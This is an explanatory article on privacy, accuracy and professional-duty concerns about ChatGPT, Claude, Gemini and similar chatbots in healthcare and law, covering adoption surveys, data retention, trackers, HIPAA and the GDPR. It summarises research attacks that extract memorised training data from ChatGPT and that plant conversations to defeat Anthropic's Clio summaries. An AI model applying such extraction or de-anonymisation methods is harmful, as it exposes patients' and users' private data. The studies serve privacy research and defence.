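# Ethical concerns about ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots in healthcare and professional work

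## Commercial chatbots and their spread into professional work

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are commercial chatbots, computer programs that answer questions, draft documents and summarise files in ordinary language for anyone who opens an account. The American company OpenAI released the first of them, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Doctors, therapists, lawyers, consultants and officials now use these programs at work, often without their employers' approval, and patients type their symptoms into them. The ethical concerns include patient records leaving a clinic's control, false medical advice, court filings that cite non-existent cases, and the question of who is responsible for the result. The programs also save professionals time and give patients explanations late at night, so much of the debate is about which uses are acceptable and under what conditions.

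Ethicists raised most of these points early. In *The Ethics of ChatGPT in Medicine and Healthcare*, Haltaufderheide and Ranisch (2024) reviewed 53 works from a July 2023 search, including early papers by Harrer, Ferrara and Currie. They repeatedly found concerns about bias, privacy, opacity and convincing but inaccurate content. Twenty of the 53 works were letters, editorials or comments.

### How the programs work and how people get them

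A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text. The model computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the words so far. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a general collection of text, then adjust it for particular uses such as conversation. The software feeds earlier turns of the conversation back into the model with each new question, so users can ask follow-ups. Unlike a search engine, which returns existing pages, a chatbot composes new text, and a fluent answer may have no source. Many chatbots can now search the web too, but the model still writes the answer.

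The prompt is everything the user sends, including pasted text and uploaded files. A lawyer who uploads a contract to ask about one clause has put the whole contract in the prompt.

A general-purpose chatbot is sold for any use. The company has not designed it for a clinical or other professional task, or sought approval for such use. Professionals mainly use these chatbots through either a consumer account or an organisation account. A consumer account is a free or paid personal account on the provider's standard terms. An employer buys an organisation account under a contract, which can limit how long the provider keeps the data, whether it trains models on them and which staff have access. Products with "health" in their names can come with either type of account. OpenAI's range in 2026 includes both, under names that are easy to mix up.

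| Product | Launch | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Anyone | Consumer account, or an organisation account if an employer buys one |
| ChatGPT Health | 7 January 2026 | A small group of early users, with a waiting list | Consumer account |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | 8 January 2026 | Staff of healthcare organisations that buy it | Organisation account |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | April 2026 | Verified US clinicians, free of charge | Individual professional account |
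| Health in ChatGPT | 23 July 2026 | Logged-in US adults | Consumer account |

ChatGPT Health let people connect data from apps, wearables and electronic medical records, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memory and stronger protections, and said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The separate space did not draw most health conversations away from the general chatbot. Among users with access, more than 70% of these conversations took place outside it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The July version therefore lets ordinary ChatGPT conversations draw on connected records, with the user's permission.

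OpenAI sells a separate product to hospitals. *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (2026) lists Boston Children's Hospital, Cedars-Sinai and HCA Healthcare among the first customers. Hospitals control who has access, and OpenAI offers them a business associate agreement, the contract that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, requires before a healthcare provider gives patient data to a vendor. Some hospitals had introduced their own chatbots much earlier. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes "InternalGPT", which an academic children's hospital launched for its employees in November 2023.

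ChatGPT for Clinicians falls between the two. Fierce Healthcare, in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, reported that any verified US physician, nurse practitioner, physician assistant or pharmacist can use it for free. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, the business associate agreement is optional and open only to eligible accounts. Because OpenAI offers the product to individuals, a hospital doctor could presumably sign up without the hospital's approval.

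### Patients

The largest figures on patients' use come from OpenAI's own message data. In its January report, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), the company counted more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT healthcare questions. One in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so in a given week. By July, the company put the weekly number at more than 300 million.

The daily figure of 40 million covers all of ChatGPT worldwide, but journalists have often misquoted it. Several outlets wrongly attributed it to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced two days after Axios published the figure in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) on 5 January. *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, wrongly described the worldwide users as Americans.

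The count also includes many messages that aren't about symptoms. People send ChatGPT between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance alone, to compare plans or sort out claims and bills. OpenAI has an interest in large numbers, because it uses the same report to urge the US Food and Drug Administration to clear a regulatory path for AI medical devices sold to consumers. One of the report's better-known statistics, that seven in ten health conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours, is less striking given that OpenAI defined clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, which leaves 15 of the 24 hours outside. The roughly 580,000 messages a week from places over half an hour's drive from a general hospital are more informative, because a chatbot may be the only quick source of an explanation there.

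Patients seldom tell their doctors that they use AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so, and 29% said that no patient ever had.

### Clinicians and lawyers

The same survey, of 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, is the source of a much-repeated claim that 81% of doctors use AI at work. In fact, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, and another 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered. The association added the two together as "awareness or use", then described the total as use in its summary. Neither figure measures chatbot use, because the survey covered 17 applications of AI of all kinds, including translation and insurance pre-authorisation. Summarising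 medical research and standards of care grew most, from 13% of physicians in 2024 to 39% in 2026. Help with diagnosis stood at 17%.

British evidence is older but more directly relevant. In *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025) report a January 2025 survey of 1,005 UK general practitioners about generative AI, the family of tools that includes chatbots. A quarter had used such tools in clinical practice, up from 20% a year before, and 71% of those users, or about one in six of all respondents, had used ChatGPT. The most common purpose was paperwork after appointments (35% of users), but 27% had asked for possible diagnoses and 24% for treatment options. Most users (71%) said the tools reduced their workload. The respondents belonged to an online doctors' network and were not a random sample of the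 profession, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

There is less evidence about officials. Blease and colleagues cite a November 2023 survey of 938 UK public-sector professionals, in which 22% used generative AI and 45% knew of colleagues who did.

Lawyers have adopted these tools quickly. LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reported on a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a legal software company. In autumn 2025, 69% used general-purpose AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier. They used it mostly to draft correspondence and do general research, and 38% of those using AI said it saved them one to five hours a week. The size of the increase may partly reflect who answered, and 8am sells software to the firms it surveyed, but other surveys support the finding. According to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas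 Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026), use among the state's attorneys rose from 30% to 62% in two years. ChatGPT was the most common tool; 63% of AI users had used it, compared with 30% for the leading legal product. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reported an even higher share in a survey of more than 700 lawyers.

### Use without permission

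Using a chatbot for work without the employer's permission, often called "shadow AI", is hard to measure because respondents have to admit to it. The best-known US figures come from Wolters Kluwer (2026), a publisher that sells approved AI tools to hospitals and so gains from alarm about unapproved ones. Its December 2025 survey of 518 healthcare professionals and administrators found that 40% had encountered unauthorised AI tools at work and 17% had used one. One in ten had used one for direct patient care. The 57% in Fierce Healthcare's headline, *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, appears to be the sum of 40 and 17. The 17% figure is the better measure of actual use, though it covers all AI tools, not only chatbots.

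In a companion article, Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported that 45% of the healthcare providers who used unapproved tools did so mainly to speed up their workflow.

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Swedish physicians were using AI tools nobody had authorised, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices. The finding emerged unexpectedly from 357 physicians' answers to open questions about AI in general. The doctors wanted second opinions on rare cases, help with documentation and a quick way to keep up with research. For clinical work, an employer's permission would not have been enough, because European Union law requires software intended for diagnosis or treatment to pass a conformity assessment first, and ChatGPT has not been through one. The survey, conducted in the winter of 2023–24, included only doctors who already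 used AI, so it shows why they used these tools but not how common the practice was among doctors.

Habits seem to have changed little since. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. All used AI, mostly on their own devices and through free applications, to think of possible diagnoses or check a dose.

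Many employers have not taken a position. Among the British general practitioners, 85% said their employer had not encouraged the tools and only 3% said it had prohibited them. In the 8am survey, 43% of respondents worked at firms with no AI policy and no plans for one, and 9% had a written policy that the firm enforced. The difference between the 69% of legal professionals who use general-purpose AI and the 46% whose firms have adopted it does not measure unapproved use, because 45% of the sample were solo practitioners, who have no employer to ask.

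### Why ECRI ranked chatbots first

Critics of medical chatbots now most readily cite the ranking in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. ECRI, an independent American non-profit that tests medical devices and investigates safety incidents, ranked chatbot misuse above a sudden loss of access to electronic records and above falsified medical products. It uses "misuse" to mean that patients and staff rely on chatbots for decisions about care without checking the answers against a knowledgeable source, even though no regulator oversees these tools as medical devices and nobody has validated them for healthcare. ECRI expects such misuse to increase as costs rise and clinics close.

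In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode, the pad that carries current safely out of a patient's body during surgery, over the shoulder blade. The chatbot said they could, but that placement puts the patient at risk of burns. Other answers included wrong diagnoses, recommendations for unnecessary tests, and invented body parts.

*AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, explains that ECRI picks the hazards it considers most urgent, which are not necessarily those that cause the most frequent or most severe incidents. The chatbots' first place therefore reflects ECRI's priorities and does not measure how often they cause injury. ECRI also tested only commonly available chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It left out products designed for health, including ChatGPT Health and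 OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that draws on medical journals. That distinction was sensible in January 2026, but it has become harder to draw since July, when OpenAI brought connected medical records into ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### Four professional duties

Doctors, therapists, lawyers, consultants and officials work under different codes, but these codes share four duties. Confidentiality requires professionals to share what a patient or client reveals only with people entitled to know it. In the American Medical Association's survey, 71% of physicians had privacy concerns about AI from outside their institution, compared with 42% for AI that their institution supplied. Competence includes knowing a tool well enough to notice when its output is wrong, but preparation is poor. Of the British general practitioners, 95% had received no training in generative AI from their employer,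 and 54% of the legal professionals worked at firms that offered none and planned none.

Professionals owe clients honesty about how they did the work as well as what the result is worth, which raises the question of when they should mention using a chatbot. Physicians do not treat this question as urgent. When asked to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI, they ranked new rules on disclosure to patients last, though a doctor who did so might still tell every patient about using AI.

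The fourth duty is to take responsibility for one's work, whatever tool produced the draft. OpenAI's help page for *ChatGPT for Clinicians* leaves responsibility for all care decisions with the clinician, and 14 of the 17 German trainees said that the decision stays with the physician. American physicians still want clearer law on who pays when a tool is wrong, and they ranked clear liability frameworks first of the seven.

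## Where information goes after it is typed into a chatbot

Suppose a hospital doctor wants to explain a discharge letter to a patient's family. The doctor opens ChatGPT in a web browser, pastes in the whole letter and asks for a version in plain English. The letter gives the patient's name, date of birth, diagnosis and medication. By the time the answer appears, the letter has left the hospital, and who can see it next depends a good deal on whether the doctor used a consumer account or an organisation account. (Whether the law lets the doctor paste the letter at all is a separate question.)

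### Trackers in the web page

The letter starts as text on a web page. Companies that run websites often add other firms' code, called third-party trackers, to their pages to count visitors or measure whether an advertisement led to a sale. Encryption protects the letter on its way to the provider, but it does not hide it from code already running inside the page.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027), accepted for a 2027 security conference, audited the web versions of 42 chatbots between 6 and 20 May 2026. Of these, 25 were general-purpose and 17 specialised in education, health or law. The researchers opened accounts, sent each chatbot two prompts, moved between the two conversations and recorded everything the browser sent. They asked the general-purpose chatbots about the weather and for a dentist in a named neighbourhood. They sent the health chatbots a message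 about anxiety and medication, and asked the legal ones about immigration status. They then searched the traffic to trackers for the prompts, the conversation titles and the account's email address.

| Result | General-purpose | Specialised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots audited | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Sent conversation titles to trackers | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Sent prompts word for word | 4 | 5 | 9 |
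| Leaked a conversation and also sent the user's email address to a tracker | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Sent the conversation and the address to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Conversation titles leak through trackers on chatbot websites. After the first exchange, the chatbot generates a short title, perhaps "Heart failure discharge letter", so that the user can find the conversation again. The website gives each conversation its own page and puts the title in the page's title field, which appears on the browser tab. Trackers routinely copy this field, which holds a summary of what the user asked rather than the product name it would hold on a shop's website. When the doctor reopens the conversation the next day, the website signals a new page view, and the tracker sends the title to the company that owns the tracker.

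To confirm this, Bekos and colleagues tested nine of the leaking general-purpose chatbots again, in a browser that logs what each piece of code reads. On all nine, opening an earlier conversation sent its title to another company. Six also leaked the title or the prompt as soon as the user submitted a question. You.com put the prompt in the page's web address, where any tracker could read it. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, a Microsoft tool that records visits for later replay copied the prompt from the text box before the chatbot produced a title.

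The email address can attach a name to the conversation. Eight general-purpose chatbots each sent both the address and the conversation to a single company. Two sent them in the same request. Four sent them separately but with a shared identifier, such as a cookie, that would let the company match them. For the other two, the company would have to guess the connection, for instance from the user's IP address. The researchers could see what left the browser, but not what Google, Meta or the other recipients did with it.

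For the letter, the address belongs to the doctor, so a leaked title alone would probably not identify the patient, but a prompt copied word for word would, because the letter contains the patient's name. Patients who ask about their own symptoms are more exposed because the account is theirs.

The results for the best-known chatbots are milder than the headline figure suggests. ChatGPT sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, but did not send whole prompts to either. OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, have since removed the trackers responsible. Claude, Gemini and Copilot are not among the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked. This is only partly reassuring for Gemini and Copilot, because the researchers did not count data that a chatbot sends to its own parent company, and Google and Microsoft were the two largest recipients of tracker traffic from the general-purpose group.

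The researchers found that only one of the seven health services, the companion mode of a chatbot called iAsk, leaked conversations. It sent the message about anxiety word for word, along with an unscrambled email address. The total of 21 counts iAsk twice because it also has an education service. Among the legal tools, AI Lawyer sent both the title and the user's email address to Meta and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it.

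Bekos and colleagues tested only websites and free accounts, from one location in the eastern United States, and accepted all tracking cookies. They did not test phone apps, paid plans or enterprise platforms, so their results don't show whether a hospital's organisation account would leak data in the same way. Reviewers for the conference were also concerned about the small number of sessions. Trackers change over time, so repeating the audit today would probably produce a different list.

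OpenAI now tells consumers that it does not share chat content for marketing or advertising. In May, however, Meta received some chat titles, which summarise the chats. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated in September, still allows it to give "limited information" to marketing partners, some of it through cookies. Two class actions filed in May 2026 accuse OpenAI of passing conversational data to trackers, and a suit filed in March accuses Perplexity, an AI search company, of the same.

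Browser extensions can also collect what users type into a chatbot. Bekos and colleagues cite a Koi Research report on extensions, marketed as privacy tools, that copied users' conversations on ten AI platforms. An organisation account offers little protection against this, because the extension runs in the doctor's browser and can read whatever the doctor can.

### Storage on the provider's servers

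The provider's servers need the user's text to produce an answer, and they usually keep it afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company saves an ordinary conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from the account at once and from its own systems within 30 days. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat longer for security or legal obligations, or if it has already de-identified the chat by removing or altering details so that nobody can reasonably tie the text to a person. A "temporary chat" does not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days.

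Uploading the letter as a file makes it harder to remove. ChatGPT can save files separately from the conversation, so a doctor who deletes the chat may leave the letter in the account.

Organisation accounts don't necessarily store less data than personal ones. Business chats also stay in OpenAI's systems by default until the user deletes them. OpenAI lets Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu customers decide how long it keeps their data, although Enterprise customers can't set a period shorter than 90 days (OpenAI, 2026). Smaller organisations on ChatGPT Business don't get this control.

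Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out similar rules for personal Claude accounts, except that Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training. For businesses, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives separate rules for the Claude app and the API, which lets a customer's own software send text to the model. The app saves chats until someone deletes them, while Anthropic normally deletes API data within 30 days.

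Notebookcheck, quoting Google's privacy hub, reported that when human reviewers have seen a chat from a personal Gemini account, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Organisations' administrators can choose how long chats are kept (Google, 2026).

| Provider | Consumer account | Organisation account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The same by default; Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu customers can set a period |
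| Anthropic | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | The same as the consumer default in the Claude app; usually 30 days for the API |
| Google | 3 to 36 months, or no automatic deletion, as the user chooses; up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed | 3, 18 or 36 months in the Gemini app, as administrators choose; 18 by default |

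Anthropic has separate retention periods for chats that its software flags as breaking its rules on acceptable use. It keeps these chats for up to two years and the software's risk scores for up to seven, for both consumers and businesses. A discharge letter about an overdose might conceivably be flagged, but Anthropic doesn't publish how often this happens to medical text.

Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store prompts or answers. This is the strongest storage promise on offer, but since June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic says it needs to compare requests over time because some attacks only become visible across many of them. The argument is plausible, but a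 hospital that relied on zero retention must now choose between that promise and these models.

### People and programs that read the letter

Providers run automated filters over what users send, mainly to catch abuse, and people sometimes read it too. On consumer accounts, OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside contractors to open chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, and improve its models unless the user has opted out of training. It may also send portions of chats to outside firms whose workers label or grade the text. OpenAI limits and logs this access, and it asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

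Microsoft tells users of its consumer Copilot not to enter confidential data that they would not want the company to use, and it gives health status as an example.

Google disconnects a consumer's Gemini chat from the account before showing it to reviewers. This is a real safeguard for most conversations, but it does much less for the discharge letter, because disconnecting the doctor's account leaves the patient's name in the text.

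Organisation accounts restrict human review of conversations. Google promises business customers that nobody will review their content without permission. For models now under Anthropic's 30-day rule, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. According to the privacy software company Usercentrics, OpenAI screens business data automatically, and people may review it under certain conditions.

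Administrators of a ChatGPT business account may read their staff's chats, and OpenAI may tell an employer that somebody has registered an account with a work email address. A hospital may want this information for its own audits, but a doctor who typed in a private health worry would have good reason to mind.

### Use in training

Chatbot companies may also use a stored letter to train their models. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and the opt-out covers only new conversations. It does not train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic and Google make the same commitment to organisations. Microsoft does not use prompts from work accounts in Copilot Chat to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its products.

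The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are an easily missed exception. If a consumer who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. With Claude, this also applies to organisation accounts, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* A doctor who clicks "thumbs down" because Claude got a dose wrong may send Anthropic the whole conversation, including any letter pasted into it. Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years, removes the user's and customer's account identifiers, and may train on it. An administrator can switch the buttons off. Google attaches the prompt to business feedback only if the user ticks a box, and does not use that feedback to train the models behind its business service.

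If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training, but does not remove it from a training run in progress and cannot remove it from models it has already trained.

### Memorisation

Many early warnings assumed that anything typed into ChatGPT might appear in an answer to someone else. In *Security Implications of AI Chatbots in Health Care*, Li (2023) gave the example of a physician who asks ChatGPT for a letter to an insurer, and argued that it could then use the patient's details in replies to other users. Li did not measure how often this happens, and the wording conflates a database with a trained model.

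A database holds the letter as a record that someone with access can search for, copy or delete. A trained model holds no such record. During training, software compares the model's prediction of each next word in a passage with the real one, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers in the model to make the real word more likely. Most passages have only a slight effect on these numbers, mixed with the effects of all the others. But if a passage appears many times in the training data, or is unusual enough, the adjustments can make its exact wording so likely that the model reproduces it when given the beginning, which researchers call memorisation. The provider can't look up or delete the letter in the model, and an outsider can't simply request it.

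Researchers have shown that language models memorise some of their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 promising samples against its training data. They confirmed that 604 were memorised, including some people's names and contact details. Some of the memorised text appeared in only one document. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage is repeated more often in the training data and when the user supplies a longer opening. One model, GPT-J, had memorised at least 1% of its training text.

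In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way to make ChatGPT depart from its usual conversational behaviour and output text from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

However, all of this text came from the public web, and none of the three studies tested conversations that users had typed into a chatbot. A letter pasted once also lacks the repetition that makes memorisation likely, and OpenAI says that it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data. In the closest medical test, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues trained an older kind of language model on hospital records and could not recover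 meaningful patient information with simple methods, though they warned that better attacks might succeed. The chance that a stranger's prompt will bring back one particular letter therefore seems low, though no one has measured it for today's chatbots. The stored copy is the more immediate risk, because anyone who gains access to it can read the whole letter.

### Connected apps

The doctor may not need to paste the letter, because chatbots can connect to email, cloud drives and, since this year, medical records, and fetch a document when the user asks about it. The fetched text becomes part of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, disconnecting the app stops future access but leaves the data in any chat that has already used it. To remove the letter, the doctor has to delete the chat as well.

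The terms that cover a text can depend on how it reaches the chatbot. Anthropic does not train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but it may train on the same content if the user pastes it into the conversation and has allowed training. Few doctors are likely to know that pasting makes a difference.

OpenAI also lets users share information through ChatGPT with outside search and shopping companies, which then apply their own terms.

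When a chatbot is connected to an employer's files through an organisation account, it usually follows the employer's existing permissions. Google's Gemini, for example, can retrieve only documents that the user already has permission to open. But if a hospital has left a folder of letters open to all staff, any employee can use Gemini to find them. The provider's contract may also exclude some features. Google's business associate agreement under HIPAA covers the Gemini app but not Gemini in Chrome or Gemini Notebook, a tool for asking questions about uploaded documents. A letter's legal protection can therefore depend on which of these products the employee uses.

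### How outsiders have obtained chats

The known exposures have had ordinary causes. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. In its account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023), the company attributed this to a bug in an open-source library. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to someone else if both people were using ChatGPT at about the same time. In the discharge letter example, that message would have been the letter itself. The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

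In the summer of 2025, users shared chats without realising how widely they could be seen. ChatGPT let people create a link to a conversation and tick a box that allowed search engines to find it. Fast Company reported in July that Google's results included about 4,500 such conversations, some about mental health and other intimate matters. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked to have the pages removed from search results. Forbes reported in August that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button made pages searchable without a clear warning. A doctor who sends a colleague a link to the simplified letter takes this kind of risk, because anyone who has the link can open the page.

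Courts can override a provider's deletion promises. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 a court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence, including those that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts. Team was a plan for organisations, so OpenAI could have kept deleted chats even from a small clinic that paid for it.

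The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep some data from April to September of that year. It stored this data separately, under the control of a small legal and security team, and said in October that it would not hand it over "at this time". In a separate dispute in the same litigation, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. De-identification protects the people in those chats only to the extent that it removes identifying details from the text, and a discharge letter contains many such details.

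Stored chats can also pass to another company if a provider goes bankrupt or reorganises. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in these cases, along with its other assets, and to disclose the data to the other parties while they examine the deal.

Even summaries of chats may reveal personal information. Anthropic uses a system called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. The system removes personal details, groups similar conversations and publishes only a description of each group. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat these protections by planting conversations. They ran a local copy of the system on invented medical chats mixed with real chats on other subjects. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's disease in up to 65% of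 cases. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. The recovery rate fell as the total number of chats grew.

Nobody has demonstrated this attack on Anthropic's live system. Anthropic commissioned an outside audit, and the auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations and then reads the published summaries. They think such an attack has become more realistic since August 2026, when Anthropic began letting outside researchers run studies on its usage data.

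## When pasting in a patient's or client's data breaks a duty

A doctor who pastes a discharge letter into ChatGPT may break a duty, depending mainly on which rules apply to them, what contract their employer has with OpenAI, and how easily the text identifies the patient. A patient who uploads the same letter breaks no duty, but US health privacy law no longer protects the uploaded copy.

### HIPAA

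HIPAA's privacy rules bind health insurers, the clearinghouses that process billing data, and healthcare providers that send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. These providers include nearly every American hospital. A therapist who accepts only private payment and never deals with insurers electronically may fall outside the rules, though state law and the profession's code still apply.

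A hospital may share identifiable health information without the patient's written permission in order to treat the patient, get paid and run its operations, and it may use outside companies to help. Any company that creates, receives, stores or transmits this information on the hospital's behalf is its "business associate", and the hospital needs a business associate agreement with that company before sending it any records. The agreement limits what the company may do with the information and requires it to keep the information secure, report breaches and, if feasible, return or destroy the information when the contract ends. Firms that merely carry information, such as the postal service or an internet provider, need no agreement. This exception doesn't cover chatbot providers, because their software processes the text and their servers usually keep a copy.

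A hospital doctor who pastes the letter into a consumer account has therefore disclosed it to a vendor with which the hospital has no agreement. HIPAA does not permit this, whatever the doctor's reasons and whether or not the vendor trains on the letter. The law presumes that such a disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information has been compromised. The hospital must weigh how easily the text identifies someone, who received it, whether anyone viewed it, and any steps taken to reduce the risk. If it can't show a low probability, it must notify the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach.

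Even with an agreement, staff should generally share only the minimum that the task requires. Explaining "heart failure" in plain English does not require a date of birth. The doctor could ask the chatbot to explain the diagnosis and leave the patient out, which would give the family much of the benefit without any disclosure.

HIPAA binds certain organisations and doesn't protect a record once it is held by anyone else. A patient isn't one of those organisations, and neither is OpenAI when it serves a consumer, because it is then working for that person and not as a hospital's business associate. A letter that a patient uploads to ChatGPT therefore becomes consumer data, subject to the provider's privacy policy, general consumer-protection law and any state privacy law, while the hospital's own copy stays under HIPAA. The law professor Glenn Cohen warns in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA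 protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that people who share their medical records with AI can expose themselves to new risks.

### The GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost every kind of personal data, so it binds law firms and consultancies as well as hospitals. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles the data only on the controller's instructions. The hospital is the controller of the discharge letter. Under an organisation account, the chatbot company normally acts as the hospital's processor, and a written contract must confine it to that role. On a consumer account, the company decides for itself how long to keep the letter and whether to train on it, which makes it a controller for those purposes. The doctor has then given the letter to a separate controller, and the hospital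 will rarely have a legal ground for doing so.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using any personal data, and it prohibits the use of health data unless an exception also applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Another covers medical care and the management of health services, if someone bound by professional secrecy does the work or takes responsibility for it. Simplifying a discharge letter could fit the care exception, but training a commercial model on it would not. A management consultant who pastes a client's staff sickness records into a chatbot can't use the care exception and would need another.

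If the chatbot company handles the letter outside the European Economic Area, the hospital also needs a legal basis for the transfer. For American providers this is usually either standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission or the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which covers only companies that have certified to it. Keeping the letter on European servers doesn't always avoid a transfer, because access by staff outside the area can also count as one.

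Patients who upload their own letters are better protected under the GDPR than under HIPAA. The GDPR does not apply to what they do for purely personal purposes, but it still binds the company that receives the letter, and they can ask that company to give them a copy of their data or delete it.

The Dutch data protection authority, in a warning republished in PrivacyWeb's *Let op gebruik AI chatbot kan leiden tot datalekken*, says that staff who enter personal data into a chatbot against their employer's rules cause a data breach. Employers must report a breach to the regulator, normally within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the employer's policy allows the chatbot, the authority doesn't call this a breach but says it is often still unlawful. A manager who approves ChatGPT without a proper contract may therefore leave the organisation breaking a different rule.

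### Secrecy and privilege

Doctors and lawyers had duties of secrecy long before data protection law, and in some countries breaching them is a crime. In Germany, a doctor, psychologist or lawyer who reveals a secret without authority commits an offence. Since 2017, German law has allowed these professionals to share secrets with outside service providers as far as the work requires, but they must bind the provider to secrecy. The standard terms of a consumer chatbot account are unlikely to do this.

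Therapists have a strong reason to want help with case notes, the material they must guard most carefully. For *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots in Mental Health*, Goldie, Dennis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Australian mental health practitioners, and 15 named writing case notes among the three most useful things a chatbot could do. One 29-year-old wanted to enter near-verbatim session notes and get back a short summary of the client's mental state. She also named privacy as her main concern and asked how anyone could keep client information confidential while using a chatbot for notes. The sample is small and partly came from the researchers' friends and family, but the conflict she describes would exist even if few practitioners shared it.

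Legal privilege, which is separate from the lawyer's duty of confidentiality, lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from a court or an opponent. The client can lose it by sharing those communications with an outsider. In February 2026 a federal court in New York considered whether privilege covers conversations with a chatbot, apparently for the first time in the United States.

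Bradley Heppner, a company executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out his defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents contained information they had given Heppner and that he had made them in order to talk to his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read them.

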